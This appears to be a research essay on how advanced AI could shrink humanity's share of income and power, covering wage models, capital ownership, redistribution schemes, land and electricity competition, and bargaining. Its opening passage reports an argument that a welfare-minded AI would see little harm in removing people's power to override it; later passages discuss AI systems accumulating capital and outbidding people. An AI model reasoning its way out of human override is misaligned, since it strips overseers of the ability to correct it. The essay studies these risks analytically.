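*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an AI system with exactly the right concern for human welfare would see little harm in removing people's power to override it. In the town, suppose residents would wrongly dismiss the system about once in ten years, losing 100 units of welfare each time, and they get 5 units a year from knowing that they could dismiss it. Abolishing that right would gain 10 units a year and lose 5. The paper cites Alexis de Tocqueville's warning about a mild and provident power that keeps people in "perpetual childhood". Designers could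 tell the system to value the override for its own sake, but they would have to decide how much welfare to give up for it, and people who care mainly about outcomes would choose a very different amount from people who care about self-rule.

Davidson's optimism depends partly on truthful AI advisers warning people in time. When a commenter asked why today's leaders so often listen to bad advisers, he conceded that the warnings might work less well for relative loss. He thought it more plausible that advisers would fail to warn of a future much worse than it could have been than of one in which everyone dies. He also tried to construct the best case against his own view, in which the people at the top don't stop the handover because they are not going to die. The universe is never used for anything that humans would value, and people whose own wants are already satisfied have little selfish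 reason to prevent that.

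## Whether human income can rise as the human share falls

Barnett and Millidge are right to be relaxed about a falling human share only if people's incomes hold up as it falls. People get income from work and from property, and advanced AI would affect the two differently.

The evidence so far suggests that workers' pay can rise as their share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also find that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages, which implies that further automation should raise pay. In a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI capital raises output by about 1.38% and wages by about 0.35%,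 so workers earn more but their share of output falls by about 1%.

This depends on how easily AI can replace workers. Economists measure that ease by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative cost changes by 1%. In the same model, more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, and also lowers wages if it is above about 3. The elasticity would be far above 3 for an AI system that could do everything a worker does, so the past offers little guidance to its effects.

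### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or compute, into every kind of useful work. He assumes that compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end. People or computers can do each kind of work:

work done = human labour + compute / α

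Here α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. It is infinite for work that no computer can do. After AGI it is finite for all work, though it may be very large. Restrepo gives the human touch of a therapist as an example. He expects that a system with enough compute, available at any hour and expert in every method, would make up for not being human, but it might cost too much to be practical.

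Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can't keep growing unless this work grows too or becomes extremely expensive. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and feeding people. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without limit even if the amount of this work stays fixed. Examples might be the arts, hospitality and the work of judges.

Restrepo shows that computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people produced food while computers expanded everything else, food would hold back the whole economy, and the price of food would rise until using compute for farming became profitable. The usual argument from comparative advantage, that each side should specialise in what it does relatively best, fails here because computers become such a large part of the economy that they produce both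 goods and determine the goods' relative price.

An example with 100 workers shows the effect on wages. Suppose output is the square root of the product of care and calculation, so the economy needs both. Replacing a worker takes 1 unit of compute in calculation and 4 units in care.

| Situation | Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
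| Computers can only calculate | 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| Computers can also provide care | 1,600 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| The same, with ten times the compute | 16,000 | 4,100 | 1 | 2.4% |

In the second row, each worker provides care that no machine can supply, and extra compute makes that care more valuable. In the third row, computers can supply care as well, so a worker is worth only the compute she saves. Output is now a simple sum:

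output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the compute in machines, H is the compute needed to replace all the workers, and A is the output that one unit of compute adds. In the example, A is 0.25 and H is 400. The wage is A multiplied by the 4 units of compute needed to replace a worker at the hardest task she can do, or 0.25 × 4 = 1. Adding compute raises output but changes neither number, so the wage stays at 1.

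Wages for supplementary work can't stay above the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers, because firms would use the compute instead.

### How far the labour share could fall

In this model, the labour share can't exceed H / (Q + H), where H is the compute equivalent of human labour and Q is machine compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second. When machines have the same compute, the labour share is at most 50%. When they have 100 times as much, it is at most 1/101, or about 1%.

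Wages are the same at both points. If replacing a person took compute worth $50,000 a year, 8 billion people would earn a total of $400 trillion a year at both, while annual output rose from $800 trillion to about $40,000 trillion. If everybody stopped working at the later point, output would fall by only about 1%, which explains Restrepo's title.

In a rough calculation in his draft notes *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham supposes that there are 100 million human-equivalent AI systems and that their number doubles every year. They would match 8 billion people after a little over six years and outnumber them 100 to one after 13. If replacing a person took 100 times as much compute, both would happen almost seven years later.

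### Higher wages than when?

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no compute at all. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce things as before and earn the old wage. In the example, total wages rise from 50 with no computers to 100 with AGI. But the proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for them.

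Today's workers already use plenty of compute, so the result doesn't mean they will keep their present pay. A worker in the second row of the table earns 2. Her wage would fall to 1 once computers could provide care, which is still twice what a worker with no computers would earn.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh start from a position like hers but reach a gloomier result. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over more complex ones each year. Automation at first raises wages, because workers can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Later, too many workers compete for the few tasks left, and wages fall until a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

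The model's starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 and a floor of 0.50, so full automation would cut wages by about 64%. Machines can do every task after 20 years in one simulation and after five in another. In both, wages collapse before full automation, after about three years in the five-year simulation, and the economy then settles into growth of 18% a year.

The two models differ less than their conclusions do. In Korinek and Suh's model, the final wage equals the wage in an economy with no automation. They report a collapse because they start from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks and labour is scarce and well paid. Restrepo reports a gain because he starts from an economy with no compute. In his model, pay can also fall suddenly when AI learns the last task a group of workers could do.

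Another assumption explains why Restrepo's final wage can exceed the no-automation wage and Korinek and Suh's can't. Korinek and Suh's model assumes that a unit of capital does exactly as much as a unit of labour at every automated task. Restrepo's allows computers to be much better at some tasks than at others, so people can gain by specialising. If replacing a carer in the example took only 1 unit of compute, the same as replacing a calculator, the final wage would be 0.5, the same as without computers.

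The path of wages also depends on whether compute or knowledge is scarce. If AI companies know how to automate work but lack the compute, Restrepo finds that total wages rise steadily during the transition, although some workers lose out temporarily. If compute is plentiful and each new capability spreads at once, wages can jump up or down, and they are more likely to fall when the new system is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could benefit workers only if AI vastly outperforms them.

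Wages can also keep rising while the labour share goes to zero. Korinek and Suh consider a world where some tasks always remain for people, but fewer each year. With their parameter values, the result depends on how fast the remaining tasks disappear:

| Yearly fall in the fraction of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
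| More than 18% | None, as wages fall to the floor and stay there |

In the 15% case, output grows by 18% a year and wages by 6%, so pay doubles about every 12 years while labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. (Korinek and Suh write that the labour share tends to one in this range, but their own growth rates imply that it tends to zero.) This depends on investment keeping up with automation, because the remaining workers' labour stays scarce only if there are enough machines.

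Even then, a rising average wage may cover only people who still have jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that near full automation, total labour income can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Suppose 100 people earn £40,000 each, and automation leaves only 20 of them with jobs, each paying £60,000. Average pay per job has risen by half, but average labour income across the 100 has fallen to £12,000.

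### Paying for people

The labour share might stay high if people want some things from other people, however good the machines are. A concert by human musicians is an example, since no robot can supply it by definition. The economist Philip Trammell examined this possibility for the research organisation Forethought. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a weak preference of this kind can be enough. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is:

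10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

A consumer buys K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services. The goods can give her at most 10 units of satisfaction and the services at most 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and eventually the price of these goods falls faster than the quantity rises. With L fixed at 1, human services take about 9% of her spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

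Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall toward zero in the long run, partly because people may never have enough of some machine-made goods. In a lawsuit, an advertising campaign or a war, each side may want to outspend the other no matter how much both already have. A total utilitarian would also never run out of uses for machines.

Time is another limit. An evening spent at a concert by human performers can't be spent on something else. Trammell expects that people who prefer driverless cars will eventually turn down a ride with a human driver even if it is free. Human performances could likewise lose their value if the alternatives became good enough.

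Trammell also expects AI to invent new goods, as companies have always done. People invented cars and smartphones, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on singers. Trammell compares human labour to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as companies invented other drinks. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. The US labour share fell anyway, because new technologies kept creating uses for capital.

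The soda comparison is weaker than the others. A new drink can replace Coca-Cola because most people want something that tastes good. If a patient wants to talk to another person, a better machine doesn't meet that want, though she may come to care less about it. Trammell acknowledges that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play. But arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of US GDP, and their wages less than 0.6%, so spending would have to shift a great deal toward such work. Cunningham notes that the trend over the past 200 years has been the opposite, from local tailors and musicians to factory clothes and recordings.

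Governments could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Reserving jobs reduces output, and the loss grows as machines improve.

Ordinary people might not earn a good income even if the labour share were high, because a few star performers might earn most of the labour income. Wages could also be high even if the labour share were low. Trammell points out that Italians receive a small part of the world's income but earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

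### Owning the machines

The human share of income, counted by ownership, can stay near 100% even if people earn no wages. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it would stay there as long as AI systems earn no wages either. Competition doesn't obviously push owners to give AI systems property, because an owner can let a system run a business without oversight and still keep the profit.

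Davidson adds that human income could dominate even if AI systems earned wages. Companies can quickly add more systems, and competition among the systems could push each one's pay down to its running cost, leaving it nothing to save. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people.

The argument is sensitive to small exceptions. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI systems own 1%, and capital earns 20% a year. People spend half of their return, so their capital grows by 10% a year, while AI systems reinvest everything. After about 53 years, AI systems own as much capital as people do. By then, people have about 150 times as much capital as they started with, but their share has fallen from 99% to 50%. Even if people own almost all capital at first, their income can therefore rise greatly while their share falls, unless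 the law prevents AI systems from owning anything or taxes them heavily.

Ownership is also very unequal. In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make inequality extreme. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by their estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as the ownership of capital.

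As rich people invest in more hammers, each hammer becomes less useful without another worker to hold it, so the return on capital falls and wages rise. Until now, this has limited this kind of inequality. The second row of the table above works the same way, because extra computers make carers more valuable. In the third row, machines no longer need workers, so the limit disappears. Rich people also tend to save more and can buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't, so Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening.

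People's incomes would also depend on the kind of capital they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City would contribute little to an automated economy, while shares in robot factories could rise sharply in value. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, since they have grown by importing equipment for workers who lacked it.

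Average income can mislead because it can rise while most people's incomes fall. For example, in a group of ten people, each might earn 7 from work, and the richest might also receive 30 from capital, for a total of 100. If full automation raised the total to 1,000 but cut each person's wage to 1, with the other 990 going to the richest person as capital income, average income would rise from 10 to 100 while median income fell from 7 to 1.

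A tax of about 6% on the capital income, shared equally, would bring the median back to 7, and a 20% tax would raise it to almost 21. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, argues on similar grounds that a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort if people could still enforce it. He cares how much people consume and sees little harm in others owning galaxies. Trammell and Patel worry more about the gap, partly because concentrated wealth brings political power.

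Collecting the tax could be hard. Trammell and Patel note that investors avoid a capital tax mostly by putting new investment elsewhere. At a return of 5% a year, a low-tax country would take about a decade to hold twice as much of an investor's capital as a high-tax one, but at 100% it would take a year or less. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. But governments would no longer need low taxes to encourage people to work. Taxing capital would still discourage saving, which would slow growth more than it does now if capital were the main source of growth.

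### Cash or capital

The proposals for sharing the income differ in how much control they give people over the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares them on this basis and leaves aside how governments would raise the money.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts that the owners of machines expect one another to make | None |
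| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Universal basic services | Free necessities, such as food and housing | The same |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the government holds | The government also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and receive dividends even if the company moves abroad |
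| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can redirect, shut down or destroy some of the equipment | Direct physical control |

Trammell and Ho include the kill switches mainly to show how far the principle could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of building ways to destroy critical infrastructure. A strike works by withdrawing labour, and the switches would let people do something similar after their labour had lost its value.

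A basic income could keep everyone's absolute income rising while the few owners of capital directed nearly all of the economy. Universal basic capital would spread control of the economy as well as income. But more individual control doesn't always mean more influence. A democratic government voting a fund's large block of shares might change a company's plans more easily than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote.

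People could also buy shares with a cash payment, so it isn't obvious that the government should choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why perhaps it should. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by a rich few, including those who would rather have spent the money. And a large fund may be able to make investments that small savers can't.

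Cash payments would not necessarily stop, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. But income from shares also depends on government, because courts must enforce the right to it. Whether anyone would keep respecting such claims depends partly on bargaining power.

### What the models take for granted

Jan Kulveit argued in February 2026 that most economic modelling of a world with AGI is irrelevant or misleading. He thinks the mathematics is usually right, but the models rest on unstated assumptions that the world stays much as it is, with governments still enforcing property rights, people's preferences staying stable, and only humans consuming. If ten such assumptions each had a 60% chance of holding, and the failure of any one could reverse the result, the conclusions would hold in about 0.6% of cases.

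One of his examples concerns comparative advantage, which economists often cite to argue that people will still find paid work. The argument works only if an AI system that does one job must leave another undone. If a company can start another copy instead, having AI do a job costs only as much as running the copy. A person might then be worth hiring only at one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum wage. Small inconveniences, such as her slowness or need for explanations, could make her not worth hiring at all.

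Restrepo's model already includes this cost, since the compute needed to replace a person sets that person's wage. But the model doesn't ensure that the wage would buy food. The comparison with an economy without compute would rule out starvation wages for workers as a group only if they could get the land and energy for their zone.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter asked for a clear case in which a hidden assumption makes a model's conclusion fail. The existence of AI consumers, for instance, doesn't undermine the prediction that the labour share will shrink. The commenter thought that economists could cover most of the problem with a single disclaimer that AI systems do what people want and that laws and markets survive. The 0.6% figure also depends on the ten conditions being independent. If most of them depend on the same two things, and each of those has a 60% chance of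 holding, the result is 36%.

Kulveit replied that the disclaimer is too vague when the question is who gets the income. He imagined a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, because people would be less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps its inventions and reinvests its profits. The systems do what the founder asked, yet no person receives the income or controls how the foundation spends it. If many owners did this, the human share could approach zero without any AI system disobeying anyone. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Trammell and Patel, who expect charitable trusts to own a growing part of the world but don't consider that AI systems might do so too.

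The commenter answered that AI systems could still invest for human owners and would need only modest reliability, enough to hand over the profits. This shows how people could keep their income, but not whether they would set up ownership that way.

Another commenter argued that AI systems may consume very little, which is why they are cheap to employ. On this view, total AI consumption might stay below human consumption even with 1,000 AI systems for every person, and what the systems buy to become more productive counts as investment. Separating investment from consumption matters for measurement, but it wouldn't help a household competing for electricity. The household gets just as little power whether a data centre uses it to build more data centres or for an AI system's own purposes.

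## Goods in fixed supply

Higher incomes help people only if the things they want are for sale in growing quantities. Economic growth can produce more cars, medicines and software, but not more land or more space on a town's best street. When the quantity of something is fixed, how much of it a person can buy depends on how her spending compares with everyone else's. Her income can quadruple and still buy her less of it if other people's spending grows faster, even without theft or coercion.

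### Relative poverty and absolute poverty

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), the economist Amartya Sen explained how a relative loss can cause an absolute one. He was writing about poverty in rich countries, in answer to sociologists who treated poverty as a form of inequality. He objected that a purely relative measure could miss a famine that struck rich and poor alike, such as the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45. He also thought it absurd to call a man poor because he could afford only one Cadillac a day while his neighbours could afford two.

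However, Sen also rejected the older method of pricing a fixed list of necessities. By that method, poverty among working-class people in York fell from 31% in 1936 to under 3% in 1951, which he thought far too comforting. He proposed looking at what people can do with what they have, which he called their capabilities. A bicycle, for example, is a commodity that gives its owner the capability to get around. In his view, poverty is an absolute lack of capabilities, but the commodities a person needs to escape it often depend on what others own.

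Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, who wrote that even the poorest respectable person in 18th-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. Avoiding shame is an absolute aim, but it requires shoes only because other people wear them. Sen also describes a family without a car in a society where most families drive. Bus services there may be poor, so the family may find it harder to travel than it would in a poorer country.

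AI agents could have the same effect. If most patients had agents that booked every doctor's appointment within a second of its release, a woman who phoned the surgery at nine would find none left, even though she had the same phone and the surgery had as many doctors as before.

On Sen's account, a falling share does harm when it reduces what people can do, but it isn't bad in itself. The next step is to find out which goods this applies to.

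### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch called a large class of goods in fixed supply "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He never defined the term precisely, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some years and at constant quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes, suburban land and leadership jobs. The limit is physical for some of these goods and social for others, such as a holiday spot that is no longer undiscovered once enough people find it.

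Access to these goods depends on a person's rank, usually by income. If two houses come up for sale in an attractive neighbourhood, the two highest bidders get them. Doubling everyone's income raises the price but doesn't change who gets the houses.

Hirsch describes two other ways in which people share out such goods. Without a price or a rule to keep people out, the good becomes crowded and everyone enjoys it less. For jobs, the entry requirements get longer, so people spend more years in education to reach posts that their parents reached with fewer. Hirsch thought these contests wasted much effort. He also called them zero-sum, but Tyssedal points out that one person's gain must be another's loss only if the supply is absolutely fixed, and a suburb can usually take a few more houses.

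Economic growth can make the best locations harder to afford because it makes them more useful. Econlib's *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality* points out that locations near centres of commerce and finance become more valuable as the economy expands, while the number of top locations stays the same.

### The land example

Suppose people and AI systems each spend the same fraction of their income on land, whether for homes, farms or data centres. In the worked case, total income rises from 100 units to about 4,450 in 30 years, so spending on land rises 44.5-fold. Because the amount of land is fixed, its price rises by the same factor. Human income rises only 4.3-fold, so people can afford about a tenth of the land they used to have, and their share of the land falls from 95% to about 9%. If the human population stays the same, each person also has 4.3 times as many produced goods.

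Whether people are better off depends on how much land matters to them. A simple formula, with both quantities measured relative to the start, is:

welfare = goods^(1 − b) × land^b

Welfare doubles when b = 0.2, falls by about a third when b = 0.5, and stays the same when b is about 0.39, where the two effects cancel.

This formula assumes that people spend the same fraction of their budgets on land however expensive it gets. In a more general version, they can find it harder or easier to replace land with other things:

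welfare = [(1 − b) × goods^r + b × land^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/e

Here e is again the elasticity of substitution, now between land and produced goods. The simple formula applies when e is 1.

| Fraction of budget spent on land at the start | Land is hard to replace (e = 0.5) | Simple formula (e = 1) | Land is easy to replace (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Welfare falls by 55% | Welfare doubles | Welfare triples |
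| 50% | Falls by 81% | Falls by 35% | Rises by 43% |
| Break-even point | 8% | 39% | 61% |

American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, and land accounts for only part of that, so a realistic b is probably well below 0.39. At that level, people end up better off under the simple formula. But if land is hard to replace, they end up worse off even at quite a small b. The outcome therefore depends largely on questions such as whether a flat in a tower can make up for a house with a garden and whether indoor farms can replace fields.

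Two further assumptions affect the result in opposite directions. The example treats humanity as one buyer, although poor households would lose land first. It also takes the 9% share of income as given, which is hard to reconcile with people owning most of the land. If people still owned 95% of it at b = 0.39, rents alone would bring them 37% of all income. For their share to fall to 9%, they would have to have sold most of their land. Owners who kept theirs would gain from the rising price, while tenants would pay more.

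### What is really fixed

Few goods are as fixed as the surface of the Earth, and supply can often grow if there is enough time.

| Good | What limits supply | How people get it | What could widen supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The Earth's surface | Mostly by paying | Taller buildings, faster transport |
| Electricity | Power plants and lines, for several years | By paying, partly at regulated rates | New plants and lines |
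| Human attention | People's waking hours | Advertising, persuasion, personal ties | More people, or AI listeners if people accept them |
| Political office | Constitutions | Elections and appointments | More seats, each with less power |
| Court time | The number of judges | Legal fees and queues | More judges, or AI judges |

Court time could run short quickly, because agents can make filing a case almost free. Suppose a court can hear 1,000 cases a year and people bring 950. If AI agents bring another 9,000 and the court picks cases at random, it will hear only about 95 of the original 950. Most people with a claim would then lose the ability to get a hearing, whatever their income. The court could hire more judges or charge higher fees, but higher fees would give hearings to those willing and able to pay for them.

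Human attention differs from land because people own all of it to begin with. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day have a daily total of 128 billion hours, and the price of those hours should rise if AI systems compete for them. At present, though, advertisers mostly pay the platforms and not the viewers. A resident who wants her neighbours to hear about a local issue would face the higher price without receiving any of the money.

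Political office is different again, because a seat is itself a share of power. A parliament that doubles its seats halves the weight of each one. Elections decide who holds the seats, so a rich bidder can buy office only indirectly, through campaigns and lobbying.

### Outbidding people for necessities

The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe includes people being priced out of necessities. They expect that if AI systems can use scarce resources more efficiently than people, economic pressure will move those resources away from human uses. They add that some things, such as AI-made entertainment, could be very cheap at the same time. A person might have unlimited films and companionship but struggle to heat her home.

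Electricity is the best current test, because data centres and households buy it from the same grids. So far the data centres belong to companies that people own, but households pay the same price whoever owns them.

In the short run, the supply of electricity is close to fixed. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, so each extra unit of demand calls on a more expensive one. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled this hour by hour in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They estimated in March that data centres had already raised US wholesale prices by 2 to 6%, and projected a rise of 20 to 50% by 2028, depending on how many data centres companies build and how heavily they use them. A later version of the estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), puts the effect at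 6.9% by 2025 and 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra payments to generators go to plants that would have run anyway. Like the landowners in the example, the owners of those plants gain because others are bidding for what they already have.

Prices have risen especially fast in PJM, the grid that serves Chicago, Virginia and much of the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to promise to be available in a later year. The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), published by an Illinois consumer group. The two big Illinois utilities now charge 29 to 50% more for power supply than two years ago. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, according to *Data centers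 drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

Over a longer period, more demand can make electricity cheaper. Much of a household's bill pays for lines and plants that cost the same however much power flows through them. Suppose these fixed costs are $600 million a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the fixed cost falls to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If serving it also requires $200 million a year of new lines, the fixed cost rises to 6.7 cents.

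*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) finds that data centres lowered household electricity rates until recently. It compares US states between 2015 and 2024 and estimates that a 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered rates by about 0.4%. Because companies may have built where power was going to be cheap anyway, the paper uses the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which helps to predict where data centres went but should not otherwise affect electricity prices. Planned highway length is a fairly weak predictor, but the result also passed a test designed for weak predictors.

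The MIT study that EconoTimes describes reached the opposite conclusion. Using data on individual utilities from 2010 to 2024, it estimated a 2.1% increase in household rates, with a larger increase at investor-owned utilities. Both estimates are small, and both rely on data from before the new PJM prices took effect. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, finds that average prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and outpaced it in 2025, for regional reasons beyond growing demand.

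*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates 371 announced data-centre projects in Texas that would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Existing summer demand on the grid ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts. Without new plants or lines, the shortfall would equal about 10 to 13% of the power supplied. With both, the grid meets all demand, but household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the peak season. That is about 9% of the national average household price, or $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If companies can also build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase is 0.92 cents.

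In this simulation, existing customers' share of the power used in Texas falls from nearly all to between about half and 70%, but they use as much as before. Their bills rise, but nobody outbids them in Kulveit and colleagues' sense. The result assumes that power plants and transmission lines are finished on time, which PJM has had trouble with.

### Can supply or law keep up?

One reply to the outbidding argument is that AI systems don't eat, so they have little use for farmland. If AI systems in the land example spend a tenth as large a share of their income on land as people do, people keep about half of the land in year 30, and at b = 0.5 people's welfare rises by 48% instead of falling by 35%.

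But AI systems need energy, and some energy needs land. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so 38.9 gigawatts would take about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.6% of Texas. If that demand grew by 25% a year, the rate for the AI part of the worked case, solar farms would cover the state in about 23 years. Nuclear power would take far less space.

Going into space would raise the limit enormously, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. AI systems may also have less reason than people to stay on Earth. Energy and raw materials from space could therefore end the competition for those goods. They would do little for someone who wants to live near her parents, and would help with food and heating only if they arrived before prices became unaffordable.

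Law can also reserve goods for people. Governments already keep land for parks and housing, and could bar AI-run companies from buying farmland. Regulators decide who pays for new power lines. In the Texas model, leaving data centres out of the group that shares transmission costs raises the household increase from 1.64 to 1.87 cents. PJM has proposed a special auction to buy more supply, which it believes will succeed only if states protect retail customers from the costs (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

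Voters are pushing for such protection. *Rising Electricity Rates*, which argues against blaming data centres, reports that the proportion of poll respondents who blamed them for higher prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. More than 300 organisations have joined a White House pledge to protect households from the costs, although EconoTimes notes that the companies' announcements give no before-and-after figures for bills. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November state consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centres out of its demand forecast. These remedies depend on politicians needing human votes, a source of bargaining power that a falling share may erode.

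### What would show which side is right

People can buy less of a good when its price grows faster than their income. In the land example, the price rises by a factor of 44.5 and income by a factor of 4.3. The comparison should use the income of a median or poorer household rather than average income. It should also use physical quantities, such as floor space, kilowatt-hours and court hearings per person, because a household that spends less on heating may have a better boiler or a colder home.

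PJM is an early test of whether supply can catch up. If its auction prices fall back once companies have had time to build plants and lines, the recent rise reflected a temporary shortage. If prices stay high for ten years while data centres keep expanding and poorer households cut their use, Kulveit and colleagues' account would look much stronger. Land will take longer to judge, and the most useful early figure would be the share of AI companies' spending that goes to land.

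## Bargaining power and the security of human property

In the land example, people lose ground because others outbid them, but they keep whatever they don't sell. Retirement savings and universal basic capital also depend on people keeping what they own. If a small share leaves people unable to defend their property, a relative loss will eventually turn into an absolute one, and Barnett's prosperous world won't last. Millidge thinks a small enough share may instead be safe because nobody would bother to take it.

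### What each side gets without a deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out how two rational parties with equal bargaining skill would divide the benefits of cooperating. The starting point is what each would get if they failed to agree, which economists now call the disagreement point. Nash showed that, under a few general assumptions, the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. If the gains are in money, the parties split them equally.

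Suppose a village earns £30,000 a year by irrigating its fields from a spring. A data centre run by AI agents moves in nearby and can earn £50,000 a year with air cooling. If the village sold its water to the centre instead, the two together would earn £100,000. A deal adds £20,000, and if they split that equally, the village ends up with £40,000 and the centre with £60,000. If better air cooling then raises what the centre can earn alone to £65,000, a deal adds only £5,000 and the village gets £32,500, though its spring and fields haven't changed.

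The village still does better than it did before the centre arrived, because Nash assumed that neither party can affect the other without consent. Suppose instead that the centre can drill boreholes that dry up the spring. Without a deal, the village now earns nothing and the centre earns £50,000. They split the remaining £50,000 equally, so the village gets £25,000. Both sides signed freely and without a fight, but the village is £5,000 a year poorer than if the centre had never come.

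Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this distinction to people and AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if:

(1 − θ) + γ > x

Here θ (theta) is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people, and γ (gamma) is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output. The last term, x, is the share of all resources that people need to match their old standard of living. If AI makes the resources people hold ten times as productive, x is 10%. If the AI could produce 95% of its output without people, and people could do no damage, it would not give them that much.

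Growth lowers x in this condition, because people can live as well as before on a smaller share. It also lowers γ, unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast as the economy. In the worked case, people able to destroy 400 units could destroy 9% of everything in year 30 but only about 1% in year 40.

In the model, bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, not from holding a large share. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A few engineers who alone could repair chipmaking machines would therefore have a stronger position than billions of people with replaceable skills. Control of the chips would likewise give leverage to whoever held it, not to humanity in general.

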